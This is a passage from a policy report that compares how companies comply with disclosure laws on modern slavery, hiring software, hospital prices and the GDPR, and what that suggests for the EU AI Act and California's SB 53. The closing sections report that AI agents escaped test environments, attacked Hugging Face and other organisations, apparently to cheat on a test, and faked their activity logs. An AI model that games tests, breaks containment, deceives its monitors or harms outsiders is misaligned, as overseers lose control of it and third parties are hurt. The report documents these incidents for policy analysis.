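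If a company publishes no modern slavery statement, a government minister can ask a court to order it to publish one. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt of court and faces an unlimited fine, as FSP's *Modern Slavery Act 2015* explains. *Independent review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 second interim report* (Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss, 2019) found that no minister had ever used the power, and Linklaters' *ESG quick guide UK Modern Slavery Act 2015 modern slavery statements* reports no known use since. The government had meant consumers, investors and campaign groups to apply the pressure instead, and no public body was in charge of checking who had published.

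Field and colleagues cited an estimate that over a third of the companies covered were not complying. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Modern Slavery Act Five Years of Reporting* (2021) put the figure at 40%, based on the Centre's own public registry of 16,000 statements. Both figures are uncertain because the government had no list of the companies covered and "carrying on a business" in the UK has no precise definition. Still, about 60% of companies seem to have published a statement even though they faced almost no legal risk if they didn't.

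The Centre found no significant improvement in the vast majority of companies' policies, practice or performance over the five years. Weak enforcement can't be the whole reason, because the Act only lists six topics that a statement "may" cover. A company could skip all six and still obey the law, and a fine for publishing nothing would not apply to a company that had published two vague paragraphs. Field and colleagues wanted Parliament to make the topics compulsory and stop letting companies report that they had taken no steps. They also wanted penalties that would escalate from warnings to fines based on turnover and the disqualification of directors.

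California avoided the worst of this by making SB 53's ten topics compulsory.

In January 2021 the UK government announced that it would introduce fines, according to BIICL's *Effectiveness of Section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act*. CMS's *Section 54 Modern Slavery Act* reports that the government was still promising to consider "penalties for non-compliance" in its 2025 Trade Strategy. A company that ignored the 2021 announcement had therefore paid no fines four years later. Linklaters' *UK government responds to House of Lords Select Committee report* notes that the government also kept publication on the official registry voluntary when a House of Lords committee asked for it to become mandatory.

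### Hiring software: when a missing document proves nothing

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 after two postponements, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. The city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection told the council in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce and Introduction 1066* (Mayuga, 2025) that an employer may not use such a tool unless it has been audited for bias within the past year. The employer must post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. An employer can comply even if the audit finds severe bias, so the law only requires disclosure of bias. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

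Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Null Compliance* that they had found bias audits from 18 of 391 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. They had trained 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and search each employer's website and job listings for up to 30 minutes.

It would be wrong to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, because the students might have missed some audits and the law may not cover every employer they checked. The law applies to a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, which the city defines as relying on its score alone, giving the score more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. The law can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses identical software, depending on how much their managers defer to the software.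 Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and nobody outside can check.

Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for the result, in which outsiders can count the employers that obey but not the ones that don't. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software at all, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have an audit that it would rather not show anyone. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

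One employer replied that it used hiring software elsewhere but had refrained from using it for jobs in New York City in order to comply with the law. This is evidence of constraint in this report's sense. Although few employers visibly obeyed the law, it changed at least one employer's conduct in a way that a count of posted audits would not show.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. A standard measure of bias divides the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most, and American employers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market scored below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

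Those clients may have been acting sensibly. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Posting a bad audit gives evidence to a future opponent in court. For an employer with a bad audit, publishing is therefore more expensive than paying the fine, so even prompt and certain fines of that size might not have led it to publish.

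New York City's AI hiring law gives the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no power to look for breaches, Wright and colleagues note, so cases have to start with a complaint. But applicants usually have no way of knowing that software rejected them. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

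According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the department received two complaints in two years, and staff on the city's phone line correctly routed three of the auditors' 12 test calls. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 problems at the same companies.

That last comparison suggests that null compliance depends partly on how hard the reviewer looks, since a competent one can find a good deal from outside. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The next few years may therefore show how many of the employers that published nothing were acting lawfully.

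### Hospital prices: what a larger fine added

American hospitals have had to publish the prices they negotiate with insurers since January 2021. According to *Tennessee hospital noncompliance with price transparency legislation for 8 common laboratory tests*, they must provide a machine-readable file covering all services and a display of 300 services for patients to compare. In the first year, a hospital that published nothing risked a fine of $300 a day, or $109,500 a year. From January 2022, the fine became $10 per bed per day, with a daily minimum of $300 and a daily maximum of $5,500, or about $2 million a year.

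Kong and Ji (2023), in *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals in December 2021 and again a year later. They counted a hospital as compliant if it had posted a file of prices by insurer and service. Compliance rose from 70.4% to 87.7%.

The larger fine may not explain all of that improvement, but the way the fine changed makes it possible to test its effect. A hospital with 25 beds risked $300 a day before and after the change, while the daily fine for one with 300 beds rose from $300 to $3,000. If the size of the fine mattered, compliance should have improved more at larger hospitals, but only between 30 and 550 beds, because extra beds outside that range made no difference to the fine. Kong and Ji found this pattern. They also found no clear link between beds and compliance within that range in 2021, before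 the fine changed, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because larger hospitals were better organised.

The effect was small. An extra $500,000 a year in potential fines was associated with a 2.9 percentage point rise in compliance (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.2). The average increase in the fine explained 13% of the improvement, or a little over two of the 17 points. The main estimate implies that a hospital whose fine had not changed would still have become about 15 points more likely to comply.

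Some of those 15 points probably came from hospitals preparing their data after a late start. But the regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, also issued its first fines in June 2022, against two hospitals in the same group, for a total of $1.2 million. The fines were public, and if they frightened all hospital administrators equally, the effect would not vary with the number of beds and the method could not detect it. The 13% therefore measures the effect of a larger maximum fine. Proving that the regulator will fine someone could have a much greater effect, which the study can't measure.

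The size of the fine does not easily explain why 429 hospitals complied in neither year. Their potential fine in 2022 averaged 0.77% of revenue, compared with 0.46% for the hospitals that complied in both years. They may have had more to hide, or judged that a regulator that had fined two hospitals was unlikely to fine them.

Not everyone agrees that compliance is high. *A Policy and Regulatory Framework to Promote Care Delivery Redesign* calls it "dismal", and a commercial data company found negotiated prices at only 65% of hospitals in October 2022. Kong and Ji used a lenient test that did not require the display for patients or the correct file name, and they searched harder than most. They suspect that some hospitals "quasi-comply" by posting a file that few people will find but that should keep the regulator away. A larger fine for having no file gives hospitals a reason to post one,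 but not to make it easy to use.

### The GDPR: two years' notice and slow cases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with personal data, so it is a substantive law and can't show whether disclosure works. It does show how companies behave when they know a large penalty is coming. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and applied it from May 25, 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Duties and fines began on the same day, so the two years before were time to prepare rather than an enforcement gap like the AI Act's.

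Many firms used that time, but many left it late. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites across the EU. By the day the law applied, 84.5% had a privacy policy, and 72.6% of those that already had one had updated it close to that date. Progress slowed noticeably afterwards. A company that expects fines to start on a fixed day will apparently get its paperwork ready for that day, as the theory of anticipatory compliance predicts for a document that staff can write quickly.

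Websites also changed their conduct, though perhaps not for long. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after the law began to apply. These suppliers often handle visitors' data, so dropping them reduced the legal risk. By the end of 2018, much of the drop had reversed. Websites may have become less cautious when regulators did not issue many fines, or the suppliers may have begun to comply with the law themselves.

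The first large fine came quickly. France's regulator fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after receiving the complaints. Others took far longer:

- Ireland's regulator opened an investigation into WhatsApp in December 2018 and fined it €225 million in September 2021, largely for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data.
- Campaigners complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR applied. Ireland announced fines of €390 million against their owner, Meta, in January 2023.
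- Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over a complaint from May 2018, and Amazon was still contesting the fine in court in 2025.

Part of the delay came from the GDPR's design. The regulator in the country where a company has its European base leads the case and has to consult its counterparts elsewhere, who can object. The AI Office acts alone, so it can skip that stage, but it still has to gather evidence, hear the company's defence and wait for the courts. A developer planning for 2027 could reasonably expect a contested case to last years.

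### How far these results carry over to AI

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Penalties imposed | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinical trial results | Over $10,000 a day per trial | None by November 2026 | 40.9% on time, 63.8% at all, from registry data in 2019 |
| UK modern slavery statements | A court order, then an unlimited fine for disobeying it | No known use | About 60%, estimated from a registry of statements in 2021 |
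| New York City hiring software | $1,500 per violation per day | None reported | 5% of employers posted audits in a 2023 search; the number covered is unknown |
| US hospital prices | $300 a day in 2021, up to $5,500 in 2022 | Two hospitals, $1.2 million in total, by the end of 2022 | 70.4% in 2021 and 87.7% in 2022, from checks of each website |
| GDPR | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Many, the first large one in January 2019 | No overall rate; 84.5% of popular websites had a privacy policy on the first day |

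The compliance figures are not a ranking. Each study defined compliance differently, and nobody knows how many employers New York City's law covers.

The biggest difference from AI is the number of organisations to watch. The FDA had 4,209 due trials to track by 2019, and the British government did not know which companies its law covered. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, of which there are probably fewer than 20. An official could check all their websites in an afternoon, and journalists and rivals will often notice a missing document first. If a letter about one overdue trial gets results within weeks, a letter about one missing framework should too, and with so few developers the regulator can write to every offender. I therefore expect the leading developers to publish the required documents far more reliably than trial sponsors did, even with no prospect of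 a fine.

That expectation doesn't extend to California's training data law, AB 2013, which also covers small developers and has no fine of its own. Nobody has a list of the systems it covers. In those respects it is closer to the modern slavery rules, so a compliance rate of 60% would not be surprising.

Null compliance could also affect the frontier laws. Outsiders can't usually see how much computing power went into a model, so a lesser-known developer that publishes nothing may be in breach or may be below the threshold. New York's registration statement should help, since it requires covered developers to declare themselves. It resembles the government list of covered companies that Field and colleagues recommended for modern slavery laws. An unregistered developer could still claim to be below the threshold, but that would give the attorney general a specific claim to test.

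The hospital study doesn't show how a larger fine would affect an AI developer. The potential fines it examined averaged 0.49% of a hospital's revenue. For a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026, the same share would be over $330 million. That is below the EU's 3% maximum but more than 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

Developers also have less reason to withhold a safety framework than sponsors have to withhold a failed trial or employers have to withhold a bad audit. A framework describes the company's own plans, and its lawyers can remove anything awkward before publication. A high publication rate among developers would therefore be weaker evidence that disclosure rules constrain them than the same rate would be for trial sponsors. Incident reports are the counterpart to failed trials, but California keeps them confidential,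 so the journalists and rivals who would spot a missing framework within a day can't tell when a report is missing.

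## Europe's year of duties without sanctions, and the months after

From August 2, 2025 to August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act imposed duties on providers of new general-purpose models, but the Commission could not fine them. The American frontier laws don't provide a comparable test of how developers behave before penalties begin, because their duties and penalties start together.

Europe's year of duties without sanctions is a messy test because the Commission promised leniency to companies that signed its Code of Practice, and providers of models already on sale had until 2027 to comply. Much of what the Act requires is confidential, so outsiders can see only part of what developers did.

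### Who signed the Code

About 26 companies had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 1, 2025, the day before the duties began (Kroet, 2025). The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few providers whose models pose a systemic risk.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. The AI Act binds all these companies if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

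A signature is weak evidence that the law constrained anyone. Signing brought a lighter administrative burden and a year in which the AI Office would assume good faith. A company that planned to do as little as possible until August 2026 had at least as much reason to sign as one that planned to comply immediately, because it would benefit more from the leniency.

The refusals are more informative. If Meta and xAI had thought the Code would have no effect until the Commission could fine them, they would have lost little by signing all of it. They seem to have expected at least some of the commitments to burden them before then.

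Most of what signatories did next is not public. The Code's transparency chapter provides a form for documenting a model, but the Act requires providers to give that documentation only to authorities and to companies that build on the model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers "have signed and are implementing" the Code. It also says that the AI Office received information during the year and held technical discussions with providers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks.

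Those discussions may well have changed some companies' practices, but outsiders cannot compare those practices before and after, and the Commission has an interest in showing that its Code works. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach that year as "very cooperative".

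The Commission had also planned to use its scientific panel to watch the developers during the gap. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported in July 2025 that the AI Office expected to act on the panel's alerts from August. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of the twelve months.

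### What the Transparency Index measured

Outsiders can at least measure what developers tell the public. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as where each company got its training data, how much computing power it used and how it enforces its usage policies. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

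The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table compares the Index's three groups with the Commission's list of signatories.

| Group | Companies | Average score | Signed the whole Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 | IBM, Writer |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI |
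| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 | Mistral |

Companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. But signing is a poor guide to how open a company is. IBM and Mistral both signed the whole Code, but their scores are more than 75 points apart. AI21 Labs is not listed as a signatory and still reached the top group. The Code might not have caused the small difference at all, because a company that already publishes a lot gives up less by signing.

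The average scores of 58 and 41 are not directly comparable, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The fall therefore does not by itself show that the AI Act failed. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, which the changed indicators alone might explain.

Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and those falls are harder to attribute to the questions. Part of Mistral's fall may reflect how much effort it put into reporting, since researchers had to gather the information for Mistral and five other companies, and companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but not in 2025.

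The larger problem is that Wan and colleagues finalised the scores before October 2025, less than two months after the duties began. Flagship models already on the EU market by August 2 did not have to comply until 2027. The Index therefore describes the industry at the start of the period without sanctions. Measuring what changed would require a second set of scores, on the same indicators, from after August 2026.

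Even then, a company could obey the Act and score badly on the Index. Training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about publicly, and the Act lets them report it to the AI Office in confidence. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the Index, also helped draft the Code, so he knows both sets of disclosures well but is not a neutral judge of whether the Code worked.

### What developers wrote on Hugging Face

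*Studying AI Act Mentions*, a study from late 2026, covers the whole year, but mostly for much smaller developers. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for explicit references to the Act. Publishers there describe what they share in a "card", similar to a readme file. The researchers collected about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and demonstration applications published up to September 2, 2026, a month after fines became possible.

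Only 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000, mentioned the AI Act, and 1,012 of those were for models. Two researchers sorted the mentions by hand and classified about 1,130 of them, or 81%, as statements about compliance or responsibility. These were typically a sentence or a paragraph in which the publisher said it complied or told users that compliance was their responsibility. They seldom explained how anyone had complied.

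This is not a compliance rate, because the Act does not require a model card to mention it. The search would have missed a publisher that posted a proper copyright policy and training summary without naming the law. Many of the two million model cards presumably describe small or specialised models that the general-purpose duties do not cover, and the platform does not host the closed flagship models of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. As with New York City's hiring law, outsiders can count those who say they comply but cannot tell how many are required to.

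The study does show that readers learn little from most of the publishers who mentioned the law. Saying that a model complies without explaining how is close to what this report calls formal compliance, and it may not even meet that standard if the required documents don't exist.

Some publishers also misunderstood the law. One argued that its model was not a general-purpose model because its training had used fewer than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, and the Act's definition contains no such threshold. Introducing fines earlier would do little to change the behavior of a publisher that believes the law doesn't apply to it.

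The best single piece of evidence that companies comply before penalties apply is a discussion thread that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote. In it, the owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, told users it had retired both models to tidy up its range and "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the AI Act in 2026. If that explanation is accurate, the law changed what the company offered before anyone could penalise the company. But it probably lost little by giving up two outdated models, and it may have been thinking of the Act's labelling rules for AI-generated images rather than its duties for general-purpose models.

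### The first letters

On August 24, 2026, 22 days after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes that in them the Office assumed providers had used the previous year to prepare. By then, a provider should have checked whether its models were general-purpose or posed a systemic risk, written its documentation, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

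In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Only 22 companies had signed any part of the Code, so at least nine recipients had signed none of it.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

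- how they protect a model from theft, whether by people or by another AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Not every provider received a request, Virkkunen said, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them for months.

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it contacted developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

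These letters are the strongest evidence that some companies waited to comply. Some of these developers had gone as long as a year without publishing a training summary, an omission anyone can see. Some did not reply when the AI Office asked informally about copyright.

But a company could receive a letter without having breached the rules. Some recipients may have had only older models, which are exempt until 2027, and others may not have considered themselves providers of general-purpose models. Ignoring an informal question broke no duty. Virkkunen did not say how many recipients fell into each group.

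Reports differ on when the requests went out. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on September 1 that the EU was seeking information from dozens of companies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October. Mätzler's date fits Virkkunen's statement on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The October requests were probably a later round about particular incidents.

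### Complaints and staff

The AI Office opened its complaint channels at about the time its powers began, so they were little help during the year without fines. Only companies that build on a model can use the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), and the whistleblower tool is for people who work with a provider. A third tool is open to everyone, but it covers finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A customer who notices that a model has no training summary therefore has no form designed for that complaint.

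PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that two of the three routes require complainants to give their names. The AI Office promises confidentiality, but a start-up whose product depends entirely on one supplier's model may still hesitate to report that supplier.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, close to the 38 that Soares reported for the AI safety team. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the team had over 40.

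A team of that size can easily write to 30 companies. The AI Office also has 34 people in its regulation and compliance team, about one for each company it wrote to in August. Assessing the replies is more work, because somebody has to judge whether a developer's account of its security is true and whether its tests were good enough.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. She expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". The third month ended in early November 2026, and the sixth will end in early February 2027.

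### No fine by early December

By December 6, 2026, four months after its powers began, the Commission had not fined a provider of a general-purpose model or announced formal proceedings against one. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

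Two incidents became public in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies over the incidents. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

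Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. A year earlier, it would have had no power to demand more.

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine it for staying silent. This is weak evidence that developers will comply without sanctions, because Hugging Face could have made the attack public itself, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. An incident that stayed inside a developer's own systems would be a much better test.

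The Commission might be unable to fine either company even now. The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some duties do begin before release, which helps the Commission's case. The Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But that duty is much narrower than a duty to keep a model contained during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI for the breakout itself on any date, so the enforcement gap made no difference in that case.

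### Early compliance, old habits or waiting?

Developers may have obeyed early because they expected enforcement, published only what they would have published without the law, or waited to comply until the Commission could enforce it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern in what companies published and when.

| Explanation | New models released soon after August 2, 2025 | Around August 2, 2026 |
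|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory compliance | Fuller documents than for models released just before that date | Little change |
| Publication that would have happened anyway | Much the same documents as for earlier models | Little change |
| Waiting | Missing or thin documents | A rush of late documents |

The evidence fits different explanations for different duties. The leading developers would probably have published most of their safety frameworks anyway, since several had adopted similar practices before any of these laws applied. Waiting better explains at least some of the missing training summaries. Anticipatory compliance has the least direct evidence, but it is also the hardest to detect, because a company that quietly ran an extra test after talking to the AI Office would leave no public trace.

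The exemption for older models allows a better test. Suppose a company released one model in July 2025 and a newly trained one that September. Only the second had to meet the new duties straight away. If the company published a training summary for the September model but not the July one, and other companies did the same, the duty itself probably caused the difference, since no company could be fined over either model at the time. Archived copies of the companies' websites would show when each summary appeared.

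The comparison has weaknesses. A company could bring a release forward to July to gain two more years, and a new version of an older model may legally count as the same model. Some companies might also write one summary for both models because covering the second takes almost no extra work. Researchers would need to include enough companies that no single firm's release schedule determined the result.

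Researchers could run a similar check on Hugging Face, which records when publishers change their files. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 132 changes that mentioned the Act and sorted them by content. Sorting them by date would show whether they cluster around August 2025, when the duties began, or August 2026, when fines became possible. A cluster in 2026 would be harder to interpret, because the Act's labelling rules for AI-generated content started to apply on the same day as the power to fine.

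Only the AI Office can run this test on the confidential documents. It can ask when a provider first wrote its technical documentation and request the earlier versions. If a provider released a new model in October 2025 and its oldest file dates from July 2026, the provider delayed writing the documentation. The AI Office could publish the number of providers that did this without naming them.

The replies to the August letters would also help explain why some developers had not published a training summary. American trial sponsors took a median of three weeks to post overdue results once the FDA wrote to them about a particular trial. If most of the developers without a summary published one within a few weeks of hearing from the AI Office, they could probably have done so much earlier. If they needed many months, the summaries may have been hard to produce, perhaps because the developers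 had kept no record of where their data came from.

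## California's first year: holding developers to the frameworks they wrote

California's attorney general could sue under SB 53 from January 1, 2026, the day the law's duties began. Within six weeks, a watchdog group had publicly accused OpenAI of breaching it, but by early December no penalty under the law had become public.

A late start can't explain that. In the February dispute over one of OpenAI's coding models, the obstacle was the wording of the company's own safety framework. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, the obstacle was the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident. The attorney general sued OpenAI over that attack, but under much older laws.

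### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which explains how OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities and what it will do about them. The rating means the model could help someone do significant damage through hacking, especially if they automated it or used it at scale.

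The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the model did not need the extra safeguards. It said the framework required them only when a high cybersecurity rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

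| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards apply | The model has a high cybersecurity rating | The model has a high cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? | Yes | No, because OpenAI judged that it lacked long-range autonomy |
| What the attorney general would have to prove | The safeguards were missing | The safeguards were missing and the model had long-range autonomy |

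OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI cited proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, as evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this.

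Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, and was now blaming the wording. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an older and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

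A model can be better than all its rivals and still fall below a threshold, so the benchmark result doesn't settle the matter. But it exposes a weakness in OpenAI's position. If no test can show for certain whether a model has long-range autonomy, the framework needs a rule for cases of doubt. OpenAI relied on its proxy tests and left the safeguards off. A more cautious framework would require the safeguards until a better test had ruled autonomy out, but SB 53 lets the developer choose between these approaches.

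The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny that any investigation existed. Prosecutors often take this position, which protects companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong but also prevents other developers from learning anything from the case. The office may have investigated and accepted OpenAI's reading, or it may never have investigated. If it has closed the matter, a short public letter explaining why would show other developers how strictly the state intends to read these documents.

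Detection, at least, was quick. The Midas Project needed only a few days and two documents that OpenAI had published itself.

### When the author of the rule is also the defendant

A company accused of breaking a statute can argue about what the statute means, but under an adherence duty, the company also wrote the text it is accused of breaking. OpenAI could say what it had meant by its own sentence, and nobody outside the company could contradict it. If a court had to accept the developer's account of its intentions, a framework would bind a developer only when the developer agreed that it did.

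A court might not accept OpenAI's reading. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. A safety framework resembles both a contract and a penal rule, because a private company writes it and the state can impose a penalty for breaking it.

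The most sensible way to interpret a framework is probably to ask how an informed outsider would have read it before the dispute began. The legislature made developers publish their frameworks so that outsiders could learn what the companies intend to do, and outsiders can't learn that if only the developer knows what the text means.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers what a company says about its compliance, but not a failure to follow its framework. A reasonable misreading might therefore defeat a claim that OpenAI misled the public, but it could at most reduce the penalty for leaving out the safeguards.

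OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by changing its framework before it released the model. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change, so a company could apparently change its framework, release a model the next day and disclose the change a month later. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because the law sets a very low floor, letting companies choose their own plans and change them as needed.

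A developer might avoid even the duty to justify a change to its framework by calling it a clarification. Suppose a framework requires a safeguard for every model with a high cybersecurity rating, and the company later says it meant only highly autonomous models. Unless the original wording already implied that limit, this is a material change whatever the company calls it, because it exempts models that the framework covered.

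This would be easier for a court to decide than the model's autonomy. A judge could compare the framework with the safety report and decide whether the report had narrowed the duty, without evaluating the model.

OpenAI published its clarification with the model, before the Midas Project made its allegation, so someone at the company had apparently compared the release with the framework and seen that the wording might cause trouble. This may be a small sign that the law constrained what OpenAI wrote, but there is no evidence that it led the company to add a safeguard. OpenAI might also have published the same explanation in 2025 to avoid criticism.

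### Why the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold"

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16, 2026, that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that models it was testing were responsible.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, told a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

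| Kind of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt, even though OpenAI had lost control |
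| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under certain conditions | Arguable |

The deception clause covers an incident only if it meets all of several conditions. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. They thought the attack might meet some of the conditions but doubted that it met all of them.

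One requirement is that the model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. The agents certainly evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

In late August, the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the attack. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This new evidence looks much more like deception of the developer, and it became public only after Snow had told the Assembly that the attack did not qualify.

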